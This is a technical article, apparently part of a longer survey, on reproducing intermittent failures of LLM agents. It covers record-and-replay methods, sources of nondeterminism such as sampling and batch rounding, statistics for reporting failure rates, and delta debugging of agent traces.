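If an agent makes the same request twice, Bernstein returns the saved replies in their recorded order. Its older key for matching requests contained only the model and the prompt, so a request at one temperature could have received a reply generated at another. A key that includes too much can prevent a request from ever matching the saved one, as when the harness writes the current time into the prompt.

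Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 across 250 replays of five workloads. The median step took 98.3% less time than in the original run, because looking up a reply is faster than generating one.

The design largely guarantees the perfect score, because replays use cached responses instead of calling the model again. As agrepl's *Why Local-First?* explains, this eliminates the model's nondeterminism. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in one of every twenty runs. If the user records a run with the mistake, all 250 replays will contain it; otherwise, none will.

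The score still has some value as a test of agrepl, because a replay could have failed if the proxy had missed a network call or if the agent's program had put something random into its requests. Neither problem caused a failure in these five workloads.

Full replay is most useful when the fault is in the harness. If the harness crashes while reading an unusual reply from the model, a full replay delivers that reply every time, and the developer can step through the code as it crashes. The developer can also use full replay to check a repair to the harness, as long as the repaired harness still sends the same requests. Full replay can't test a repair to the stock agent's *place_order* tool, because the tool's new code never runs and the harness receives the saved message that the broker has sold 1,000 shares.

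### Cut-point replay

Chronicle, the recorder by Chawla and Koul, was built to test repairs like this one. It works as follows:

1. The developer marks each boundary with one line of code. Decisions about which part of the agent acts next count as boundaries too.
2. During the run, Chronicle saves each crossing of a boundary as a numbered envelope, a record that nobody can change afterwards.
3. After a failure, the developer chooses which crossings should run live.
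4. Chronicle runs the agent again. A live crossing executes the current code. Any other crossing receives the saved output with the same name and number, so the second call to *agent* gets the output of *agent[2]*.
5. Chronicle checks the number of calls. If the new run crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the old one did, the replay stops with an error.
6. A failure check examines what the agent did, such as which tool it called and whether the tool refused.

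The test for the stock agent, which turned a request to sell about $1,000 of stock into a $190,000 sale, uses this plan:

```
agent[1]         from the record   order to sell 1000 shares
place_order[1]   live              current code of the tool
agent[2]         live              closing message
```

Taking *agent[1]* from the record guarantees that the tool receives the bad order, which a live model might not produce again. The old tool sells the shares, so the test fails. The repaired tool caps the dollar value of an order, so it rejects this one and the test passes. The test also passes, as it should, when a developer only rewords the repaired version's text.

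This repair doesn't correct the model's misunderstanding. With a $10,000 cap, for example, the model could still turn a request to sell $50 of the same stock into an order for 50 shares, worth $9,500, and the tool would accept it. The test proves only that the tool now stops the recorded order.

Chawla and Koul built six incidents of this kind. The other five involve a refund based on an order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account, and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test failed on the old code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless edit of it. Because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together, this result confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how many faults the method would find in practice.

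To measure how well the tests detect damage to a repair, they also made 192 altered copies of the repaired tools, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different number or a reversed comparison. A test catches a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the undamaged repair. The cut-point tests caught 51 mutants, while a baseline that used the recorded answer at every boundary caught none.

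The baseline could not have caught any, since it never runs the tool. A more demanding comparison would be an ordinary test that calls *place_order* directly with a quantity of 1000. That test would also run the repaired code, and for the trade it would probably give the same result. But cut-point replay also runs the harness around the tool and whatever the agent does after a refusal, and the developer doesn't have to invent the inputs.

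The other 141 mutants survived for two reasons:

- No test based on these recordings could have caught 110 of them. Some changed code that the recorded input never reaches. Others changed the rule without changing its decision on that input. If the code blocks orders *above* a limit, for instance, and a mutant blocks orders *at or above* it, both versions block an order far above the limit.
- The remaining 31 changed parts of the tool's output that the check deliberately ignores, such as a status label. They still blocked the unsafe action.

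The tests therefore caught every mutant that let the recorded unsafe action through. Excluding the 110, they caught 51 of 82, or 62%. But to check whether the cap works just below and just above its limit, a developer needs more recordings or handwritten tests.

The evaluation is also limited because all six agents took only three steps and used simulated models that always give the same answer. The live closing message in the trade test therefore doesn't show how a real model would respond to a refusal. A real model might apologize or split the sale into smaller orders that each stay under the cap. Chronicle can't record parallel tool calls, and it can't yet repeat an error that a recorded tool raised, so it would have trouble replaying an incident that began with a timeout.

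The call count can miss changes too. Suppose the old code checks the account balance and then places the order, while the new code places the order first. Each boundary is still crossed once, so Chronicle reports no error. Chawla and Koul suggest adding a check on the sequence of the recorded calls.

Hidden state, such as a clock or database that a tool reads internally, is harder to handle. If *place_order* refuses orders after the market closes, the live test could pass in the evening because the market is closed and fail the next morning. Any unmarked call also runs live without a warning.

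Other tools, including Luan and colleagues' recorder described earlier, let a real model take over after the cut. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) also lets a developer change one step before the model continues, by forcing a different action, replacing a tool's result, editing the context or switching to another model. The live model can answer differently each time, so a single continuation is weak evidence that a repair works. Shah therefore repeats the continuation and reports how often each outcome occurs.

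### Action replay

In action replay, software executes the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment, without calling the model. This is the closest equivalent to replaying a user's taps.

For coding agents, the web page *reproducible agent trajectory* gives two criteria for a successful replay. The recorded edits must produce the same files when applied to the version of the code the agent started with, and the recorded commands must print the same output, character for character.

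A run that meets both criteria is good evidence that the recorded actions, rather than some unrecorded change, produced the final files. The maintainer can also stop after any action and inspect the files. For the stock agent, replaying the recorded order in a simulated account would sell 1,000 shares, which would confirm that the order caused the oversized sale but wouldn't explain why the model entered that number.

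If the output differs, the commands probably depended on something outside the log, such as an installed package, a website or a random number. The difference may also be harmless, since many test programs print how long they took, which is enough to make an exact comparison fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, masked times and similar values before comparing outputs, and could replay 70 of 94 coding runs.

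The copy has to be fresh because a used environment can hide missing steps. In *HerAgent* (2026), an agent works out how to set up a software project. Along the way, it may change a directory or install a package without adding the command to its final script, which then works only on that machine. *HerAgent* therefore runs the script again in a clean container and accepts the setup only if this run also succeeds.

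An action replay, like a replayed user session, can't adapt to a changed interface, but a live agent might. So a failed action replay is poor evidence that the agent would fail today.

### Rerun

A rerun starts the agent from the same task and lets the model make every decision again. If the failure returns, the maintainer knows that it can happen with the current model, tools and data, which none of the other methods can show on its own.

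The result is harder to interpret when the failure doesn't return. If the stock agent sells 5 shares this time, the model may have interpreted the request correctly by chance, the provider may have updated the model, or the broker may have rewritten its tool's description. The maintainer can't tell which from the new run alone. Khatchadourian suggests giving the agent a fixed environment, or fixed rules for what the tools return, to separate changes in the agent's behavior from changes in the tools.

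Runs that end in the same decision can still differ in the agent's actions. In one of Khatchadourian's test cases, an agent had to handle a trade record with a negative price. It decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. Comparing the decisions would not have helped a maintainer investigate a missing alert.

A rerun is also a poor test of a repair. When Luan and colleagues restarted failed tasks without changing anything, the original failure did not recur in about a third of the attempts. Yet they tried three restart methods, two of which gave the agents feedback on the failed answer, and none solved more than 6.9% of the tasks within three attempts. Most of the runs without the original failure must have failed in some other way. A developer who had changed the code and checked only for the old failure could have mistaken its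 absence for a successful repair.

### Requests that the record cannot answer

A replay can continue from the record only while the agent makes the same requests as in the recorded run. Suppose the developer fixes the stock agent by making it convert dollars into shares. The new code calls the *get_price* tool before placing the order, but the old run never called it, so the record has no reply to that call.

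When a request has no recorded answer, the replay software can stop, send the request to a live system, or make up an answer. *NovaFabric* stops by default, and it also stops when the run ends with recorded answers left over. Stopping at least shows the developer where the new code departs from the old run. Bernstein's error message includes instructions for making a new recording, and Docker recommends recording again after a significant change to an agent's instructions. But a new recording may be useless for a bug report, because the failure may not happen again.

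Calling tools live during a replay works better for some tools than for others. *get_price* would return today's price, not the price at the time of the sale. A tool that works on files may give the right answer if the software first restores the files to their state at the time of the original call. *TVCACHE* (2026), which stores tool results to speed up agent training, takes this approach. A command that reads a file can return different text before and after an edit, so the system compares the whole sequence of earlier calls, not just the latest one. When only part of the sequence is in storage, it runs the remaining calls in a saved copy of the sandbox or runs the whole sequence in a new one.

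But even when the tool answers correctly, the replay may lack a recorded model output. With the price available, the repaired agent sells 5 shares instead of 1,000, so the model's next context contains a different result. The original model never received that context, so no search of the record can find an output for it. From this point on, the replay needs a live model or an invented answer.

Chronicle can hide this problem because it selects saved outputs by name and number. A developer can run only *place_order[1]* live and take both model calls from the record, which tests the cap without paying for a model. But after the tool refuses the order, Chronicle still returns the old closing message, which the model wrote after a completed sale. The check on the tool remains valid, but the message no longer fits the run. A recorder that compares the content of each request would have stopped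 instead of returning that message.

Some systems use a language model to invent missing tool results. *Firefly* (2026) describes one for training and testing agents. If a request differs from a saved one only in a minor detail, such as the file format, a model writes a new reply based on the saved data. If the meaning differs, the agent receives an error. In the evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, gives a model the eight most similar saved requests and has it write a plausible reply. It stores the invented replies separately from the real ones so that researchers can replace the invented ones later.

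Plausible replies may be good enough for training, but they are risky in a bug report. If a model invented a price of $1 for Acme, an order for 1,000 shares would be correct, and the replay would not show the failure. Any replay that contains invented replies should at least mark them, as *GroupTravelBench* does.

A reply can also be missing because the recorder never saved it in full. By default, *NovaFabric* keeps only a hash of some tool results, which is a short code computed from the data. Software can use the hash to check whether a new result matches the original, but can't recover the original from it for a replay.

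### Actions that change something

The trade test has to fail on the old code, so the old code has to run. If *place_order* is still connected to the real broker, each test run sells another 1,000 shares. In the file-deletion incident, the old code would delete the production file again. Chawla and Koul therefore advise developers to use a sandbox whenever a destructive tool runs live. The same precaution applies to action replay and reruns.

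A container can provide a disposable copy of the agent's files but not of the broker, so the developer also needs a practice account or a simulated service. It must behave like the real broker in the ways that matter to the test. If the practice account rejects any order above $100,000, the old code will appear safe. The developer also has to reset the account between runs, or the second test may fail because the shares are gone.

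*NovaFabric* requires separate permissions to run tools live, depending on whether they only read data, write data, affect outside systems, or have unknown effects. Every tool connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools) falls in the last group. A developer who wants to run a harmless MCP lookup live therefore has to grant the same permission as for a dangerous MCP tool.

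Software can also run tools live when the developer thinks it is using the record. The September 2026 evaluation of *NovaFabric* replayed ten scenarios in a mode meant to use saved answers. None of the replays called a live model, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. The other eight got stuck trying to reach other computers, because the software replaced only the model's answers and ran the tools for real. The software's report still counted the tool calls as answered from the record.

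The version released in October returns saved results for MCP tools and for other tools the developer has declared. It reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so an undeclared tool could still reach a real service. The developer has not yet repeated the evaluation with this version.

Blocking the network, as agrepl does, prevents that but doesn't protect local files, because a coding agent's local commands never pass through the proxy. If the agent deleted a folder in the original run, the replayed harness receives the same instruction from the saved model output and deletes the folder again. Because the local tools run live, this is not a full replay in the strict sense. A maintainer who receives a recording like this from a stranger should replay it only in a disposable environment.

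## Why a repeated agent run differs, and how to reproduce an occasional failure

If a rerun of the stock agent sells 5 shares instead of 1,000 and nobody has changed the code, the difference must come from θ, ε or e in the formulas for the agent's loop. Random sampling and rounding errors are part of ε. A model update changes θ, and a new stock price or another agent's trade changes e.

### Random sampling

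A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the stock agent's model gives the quantity "5" a probability of 0.9 and "1000" a probability of 0.1, about one run in ten will sell 1,000 shares.

The usual remedy is to set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. In this example, that would hide the bug, because the agent would sell 5 shares every time. A maintainer should therefore try to reproduce a failure at the temperature where it occurred.

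Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent perform worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents at each model's recommended temperature and at 0. With the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2's results did not differ significantly between the two settings.

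Fixing the random seed repeats the same random draws without changing the original temperature. But Khatchadourian warns that a seed doesn't guarantee identical runs on a remote service, or even on a local one.

### Rounding that depends on other users

Even at temperature 0, the same request can produce different answers. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

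A model server combines requests from several users into a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server's chips add numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, explains that the server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same requests again. A user can't arrange that, because the batch depends on how busy the server is. The same request can therefore get slightly different token probabilities each time, and if two tokens are nearly tied, their ranking can change.

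To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

This matters only when the top candidates for the next token are nearly tied, which is rare. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, and the variation grew with batch size. An agent that writes thousands of tokens still encounters many near-ties.

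The direct remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the chips add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It is slower because the chips can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions.

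The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server producing 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, batch-invariant mode slowed all of them, and the rate fell to 415. Their system generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in batches of a fixed size. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. Only the requests that need repeatable answers require this check, and more than half of those finish without going back.

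*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy requests. In one test, generating a token took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant software and 32.6 with CoRun.

The guarantee holds only for the same hardware, software versions, number format and division of the model among chips. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) concludes that a replay with a live model is valid only within one such fixed setup. A maintainer who uses a hosted model usually can't fix that setup or choose batch-invariant inference. The paper also recommends first measuring how much the results vary when nothing has changed, then ignoring any effect smaller than that variation.

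A total score can make this variation look smaller than it is. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports six repeats of a 1,540-question test, all with a hosted model at temperature 0. The best and worst totals were only 13 questions apart. The first two runs differed by one correct answer overall, but their scores differed in three of the four question categories, so some gains and losses must have canceled out. Someone investigating one wrong answer would need the results for that question.

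### Models that change or disappear

The model behind a name can change, so using a dated version name gives some protection while the provider still offers that version. But *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) cautions that identical recorded settings don't prove that the provider performed identical computations. Comparing answers can reveal a change, but the maintainer needs many answers from before and after the suspected change, because a single different answer could also come from sampling or from how the provider batched the request.

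With an open-weight model, the developer can keep a copy of the weights, which requires storage and suitable hardware to run them. The log must identify the exact copy, because a short local name can point to different weights later.

If the provider withdraws a closed model, only its recorded outputs remain, but they can still be used to replay an agent's actions. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed 71 failed runs of an agent that had used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The log contained the code the agent wrote to act, so these action replays didn't need the model.

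### An environment that changes

Freezing the environment removes many of the other differences. A developer can save the agent's files and software in a container, disconnect it from the network and answer calls to outside services with recorded responses. However, a rerun against the frozen copy can't show whether the agent still fails on the live site. Some runs are also hard to freeze. In the coding runs that Shen and colleagues could not replay, the printed output included values that changed each time.

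A container doesn't freeze clocks or random numbers, so they need to be controlled separately. *ContractBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with expiring data and limits on how often they may call a service, uses a simulated clock and fixed seeds. Most of the remaining variation came from 8 of its 33 tasks. In one, the agent had to wait after a service refused a request, and five of the models gave inconsistent results over three runs. *ContractBench* attributes the variation to the agents' strategies. However, a simulated clock doesn't control rounding on the model's servers, which can vary with the batch, so some of these strategies may have changed for that reason.

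Code that reads the real clock can be easy to overlook. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system with two replay modes. Such code passes in the permissive mode but fails in the strict mode, which identifies the event responsible.

A hidden random number can greatly affect whether a replay matches the original run. Liu and Lu did 71 replays on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps such as email and music. They counted a replay as a match if its printed output, its database changes and the benchmark's verdict all agreed with the original. With a fixed seed, only 42 replays matched. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

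Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29 unmatched runs, the first difference was in the expiry time of a login credential. When the researchers let these runs continue, 24 ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original, and the other could not be measured. Comparing only database changes and verdicts raised the number of matches from 42 to 66 without the extra resets, and from 68 to 70 with them.

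Replays that match can still differ in a way that matters later. For one run, both ways of replaying it passed every check, but the agent's 20 logins produced 20 different credentials in the first replay and the same credential every time in the second. The comparison missed this because the output contained only the first credential, which was identical in both. Liu and Lu then added a short program to log out with the latest credential and try to create a playlist with the first one. This worked in the first replay, but in the second the app refused the request because logging out had canceled the credential. In cut-point replay, where a live agent may take over partway through, a hidden difference like this could cause a failure the user never had, or prevent the one they did.

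Other users and parallel agents are harder to keep the same between runs. If two agents trade from the same account, whether a trade succeeds may depend on which agent's request arrives first. The developer can give each agent its own copy of the account, but then failures caused by sharing the account can't occur. To reproduce such a failure, the developer has to record the order in which the account received the requests and enforce it during the replay, much as rr does for threads.

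### How much coding agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of the combined effect. They ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub with tests that check the agent's repair. They tried all twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on each problem, producing 60,000 trajectories.

For a given combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in one harness.

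Temperature 0 delayed the divergence between runs. The median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B. Positions 56 and 32 are still very early in a run that may involve dozens of commands.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, for example, Qwen3-32B had to change Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that programs could loop over it directly. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, the first run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code." The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The second run succeeded. The first found the right file but failed the task because it inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file.

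Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that grew into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but two runs can't establish that the wording at token 94 decided the result. The first run had found the right file and only later made the mistake that caused it to fail, so it might have succeeded on another attempt from the same point. Testing the claim would require continuing each version many times.

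The results for individual problems matter more for bug reports than the total scores. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the researchers estimate that at least one of five attempts would succeed on 52.9% of problems, and that all five would succeed on 15.5%. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of problems on which five attempts would produce both successes and failures. A user may report one of those failures accurately, and the maintainer may still see the agent succeed when rerunning the same problem.

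More capable models also vary from run to run. Shen and colleagues ran a newer open-weight model eight times on each of 150 problems from the same collection. It succeeded every time on 77 problems, never on 28, and sometimes on the other 45.

### How much of the variation comes from the model

In the coding study, both the model and the environment could vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removed variation in the environment by giving agents ten simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Six models each carried out 19 tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, ten times, producing 1,140 traces. The temperature was 1.0, so the results reflect both random sampling and any effects of the provider's servers.

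Yagubyan compared the tools that each pair of runs had called:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one list of tool names into the other ÷ length of the longer list)

A value of 1 means that the two runs called the same tools in the same order. The average was 0.87, and a similar measure for the arguments given to the tools averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages were identical. Agents therefore usually followed the same procedure but filled in the details differently.

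About 60% of the first differences between repeated runs appeared in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that checking only those steps would catch most of the variation. But many of these tasks needed only one to three tool calls, so the first two steps were often most of the run. The figure may not apply to an agent that makes a hundred calls.

Runs failed more often when the choice of tools varied more. Where the tool lists were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less alike. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to correctness, probably because many differences were harmless, such as a search worded another way. The stock agent is an exception because its mistake is in an argument.

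Limiting the model's choices with a harness doesn't reliably make runs repeat. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, allowed only one tool at each stage and checked the agent's outputs. Across two tasks and two models, exact repetition improved significantly in one of the four combinations, got worse in two and did not change significantly in the other. According to Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Dhage removed the remaining variation in most combinations by also checking the agent's plan before it could use any tools. Adding such a harness to reproduce a reported failure has the same drawback as setting the temperature to 0, because it runs a different agent from the one that failed.

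### Why two long runs rarely match

A simple bound explains why long runs almost never repeat exactly. Suppose an agent makes L decisions, and a second run makes the same decision as the first with probability at most k each time, independently of the others. The probabilities multiply, as they do for the actions in a replayed user session:

P(the runs agree on all L decisions) ≤ k^L

With 100 decisions, the bound is 0.37 for k = 0.99 and 0.006 for k = 0.95. An agent that repeats each decision 95% of the time will therefore reproduce a whole run of this length less than once in a hundred attempts.

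Real decisions are not independent, since an early choice changes the later ones. The bound still holds if k is the highest chance of agreement at any step, *given that the runs have agreed so far*. Once the runs differ at one step, later agreement can't make them match.

Decisions that are certain don't count toward L, because they repeat with probability 1. If 90 of the 100 decisions are certain, the bound for k = 0.95 rises from 0.006 to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This is one reason short, strictly guided tasks repeat more reliably than open-ended ones.

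Similarly, if every token had the same chance of matching, a median first difference at token 56 would mean that chance was about 98.8%. Even with such high agreement, two runs would usually differ within the first few sentences. They can still reach the same outcome, because the bound applies only to whether their whole sequences of decisions match.

### Degrees of match

Two people can therefore compare the same two runs and disagree about whether the agent repeated itself. The table applies Khatchadourian's five levels of comparison to the stock agent.

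| Degree of match | What has to be the same | Difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final decision | One run checked the price and the other didn't |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent used | One run placed the order twice |
| Sequence of tools | The tools, their order and any repeats | One run sold 1,000 shares and the other sold 5 |
| Sequence with arguments | The inputs as well | The broker accepted one order and rejected the other |
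| Full record | The results as well | Anything the recorder didn't save |

Two runs that match on a fuller record also match on the simpler ones. For example, runs with the same sequence of tools must have used the same set of tools. The decision is an exception, since Khatchadourian found three groups of runs with identical sequences of tool names but different decisions.

Measured reproducibility can depend heavily on what is compared. One configuration, with Claude Sonnet 4, handled 50 invented problems in financial data three times each. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and followed the same tool sequence in 26%. An auditor who reported only that the agent was "84% reproducible" would omit that its tool sequence usually varied between runs.

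The auditor must also report the number of runs, because a difference is more likely to appear in more runs. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time.

Newer models still repeat their decisions more consistently than their full records. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs for a case gave the most common decision, but only 45% to 52% had the most common full record. With three runs, the lowest possible figure is 33%, which occurs when all three records differ.

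In one of these cases, all three runs called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate the problem to a person. But the first run worded its search for earlier repairs differently and found nothing, while the other two found an entry that summarized 50 similar cases. Comparing only the decisions or the tool names would not have revealed this difference.

An agent's decisions can also vary between runs. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyze the same data repeatedly and reach a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Two runs using the same model disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra.

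Requiring a full match would rule out many useful reproductions. Mandl and colleagues propose choosing in advance the properties that matter for the next stage of the work, and treating two results as equivalent if those properties match. For a code change, the properties might include the tested behavior, any new dependencies and the files the agent modified. For a bug report, the most important property is the verdict of the failure check. If the stock agent again sells far more than the user asked for, the maintainer has reproduced the failure, even if the agent's closing message is worded differently.

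### Reporting a failure as a rate

With an occasional failure, "I couldn't reproduce it" means little without the number of attempts. If the failure occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then:

P(no failure in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the maintainer needs enough runs to bring this down to 0.05. Solving for n gives:

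n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Three attempts are enough to reproduce a failure that returns about two thirds of the time, as the failures in Luan and colleagues' restarted tasks did on average. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, three attempts have an 86% chance of missing it. A rare failure can still matter a great deal. An agent that runs 10,000 times a day and fails in 0.1% of runs fails about ten times a day, but a maintainer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

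The formula also works in the other direction. If n runs produce no failure, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 runs without a failure, the maintainer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. This approximation, 3/n for n runs, is a little high when n is small. Shen and colleagues' agent solved 77 coding problems eight times out of eight, but by the exact formula, its failure rate on any one of them could still be up to 31%.

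If the failure does appear, the report can give its rate and enough detail for someone else to check it. An invented entry for the stock agent might look like this:

```
failure check   order worth more than twice the requested amount
setup           model version, temperature, harness version, saved prices
runs            60, each with a fresh practice account, over three days
failures        3 (5%; 95% interval: 2% to 14%)
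```

The interval is wide because it is based on only three failures. It also assumes that every run had the same chance of failing. If the provider updated the model on the second day, the 5% averages the failure rates of two different agents. Without fresh accounts, the later runs would also have depended on the earlier ones. Spreading the runs over several days can cover different server loads, but it gives the provider more time to change the model, so the maintainer should log the model version reported for each run.

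Starting from a recorded beginning can reduce the number of runs needed to reproduce a failure. Suppose the stock agent fails only if it first misreads a search result, which happens in 20% of runs, and then picks the wrong quantity, which happens in 5% of the runs with that misreading. The overall failure rate is 1%, so a maintainer needs 299 fresh runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. With cut-point replay, the maintainer can take the misreading from the record and let the model continue live from there, which reduces the number of runs to 59. About 5% of these replayed runs will fail, and reporting that as the agent's overall failure rate would overstate it fivefold.

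Testing a repair can take far more runs than reproducing the failure. If the failure occurred in 20% of runs before the repair, 14 runs without a failure are good evidence that the rate has fallen, but not that it is zero. If the repair only halves the rate, from 20% to 10%, the developer needs about 200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a repair to a tool, cut-point replay can avoid most of this work.

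The same problem affects claims that a new version is better overall. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36.

### What a single recording proves

An authentic recording of a failure proves that it happened at least once. If the log and the broker's records both show that the stock agent sold 1,000 shares, the report is still true after 100 correct reruns. Those reruns indicate that the failure rate under their conditions is probably below 3%. The original run may have been a rare failure under the same conditions, or the model, the prices or the server load may have been different.

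A maintainer can learn little from the recording alone about how often the agent fails. Users send in recordings because something went wrong, so the maintainer sees the failure but not the successful runs. One recording could come from an agent that fails every second run or once in a million runs. Even with ten recordings from ten users, the maintainer can't tell which without knowing how many times people ran the agent.

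If the harness logs every run, a developer can estimate the failure rate without rerunning anything. For example, 12 oversized orders in 4,000 logged runs give an estimate of 0.3%. This estimate covers the models, prices and requests that users really had, which a later test may be unable to recreate. The developer needs a failure check that works on the logs, and the estimate will be too low if the check misses silent failures or if the harness tends to lose the logs of runs that crash.

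## Finding the steps that caused the failure

The stock agent's run has only two turns, so a maintainer can find the bad order by reading the log. A coding agent's trace often has more than a hundred steps, many of them harmless searches and file reads. The maintainer can shorten such a trace by removing steps and replaying the rest. To test a suspected step, the maintainer can change it and see whether the run then succeeds.

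### Delta debugging

People were shortening recordings of failures long before there were AI agents. In July 1999, Mozilla's tracker had more than 370 open reports that nobody had simplified, and Netscape asked volunteers to strip out the irrelevant details. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the job with an algorithm called delta debugging:

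1. Split the recording in half and replay each half alone. If one half still triggers the failure, discard the other and repeat.
2. If neither half does, split the recording into smaller pieces. Replay each piece alone, then replay the recording with one piece left out at a time. Keep any shorter version that still fails.
3. Stop when the pieces are single actions and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

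In one of their examples, a recording has eight actions, and the failure needs actions 1, 7 and 8. These are some of the tests:

```
1 2 3 4 . . . .    no failure
. . . . 5 6 7 8    no failure
1 2 . . 5 6 7 8    failure, so drop 3 and 4
1 2 . . . . 7 8    failure, so drop 5 and 6
1 . . . . . 7 8    failure, so drop 2
```

The whole search takes 19 different tests. The result may not be the shortest possible, because the failure could still occur with two actions removed together even if removing either one alone prevents it. Guaranteeing the shortest version could require testing nearly all 2ⁿ subsets of n actions. Delta debugging needs at most n² + 3n tests, and only about 2 log₂ n if a single action is responsible.

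Zeller and Hildebrandt tried the algorithm on a real Mozilla bug report. The user had printed a Bugzilla page to a file with changed margins, and the browser had crashed when they did the same again. The recorded session contained 95 user actions. In 82 replays, which took 21 minutes, the algorithm reduced these to three: pressing P while holding Alt, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The margins, the file and the second printing had nothing to do with the crash. In another 57 tests, the algorithm cut the page from 896 lines of HTML to one.

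The failure check has to be strict, or the shortened recording may trigger a different bug. When Zeller and Hildebrandt counted any crash of the text formatter NROFF as the failure, they reduced one input from 1,000 characters to 2. When they also required the same stack trace, the shortest version they found had 60 characters.

Agents' traces are harder to shorten, partly because many steps depend on earlier ones. Removing the command that creates a file, for example, also breaks every later edit to it. Some failures are also intermittent. If a failure appears in only 20% of replays, removing an irrelevant step will seem to fix it four times out of five, and the algorithm will wrongly keep the step. Being reasonably sure of seeing such a failure takes 14 replays per version, so the 19 tests in the example could take up to 266 replays.

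### Minimizing agents' traces

In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system that improves an agent's harness by studying its failed runs. To find out how far such runs can be shortened, they used about 300 coding tasks, each with one successful and one failed run by the same agent. They counted every prompt, model output and tool result as a step.

A second model, called the supervisor, read each trace and proposed which steps to keep. The researchers then tested the proposal:

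1. They started a fresh container with the project's original code.
2. They did an action replay of the kept commands and file edits.
3. After the last kept action, the agent continued live until it stopped.
4. They ran the task's own tests and accepted the shorter trace only if exactly the same tests failed as before.

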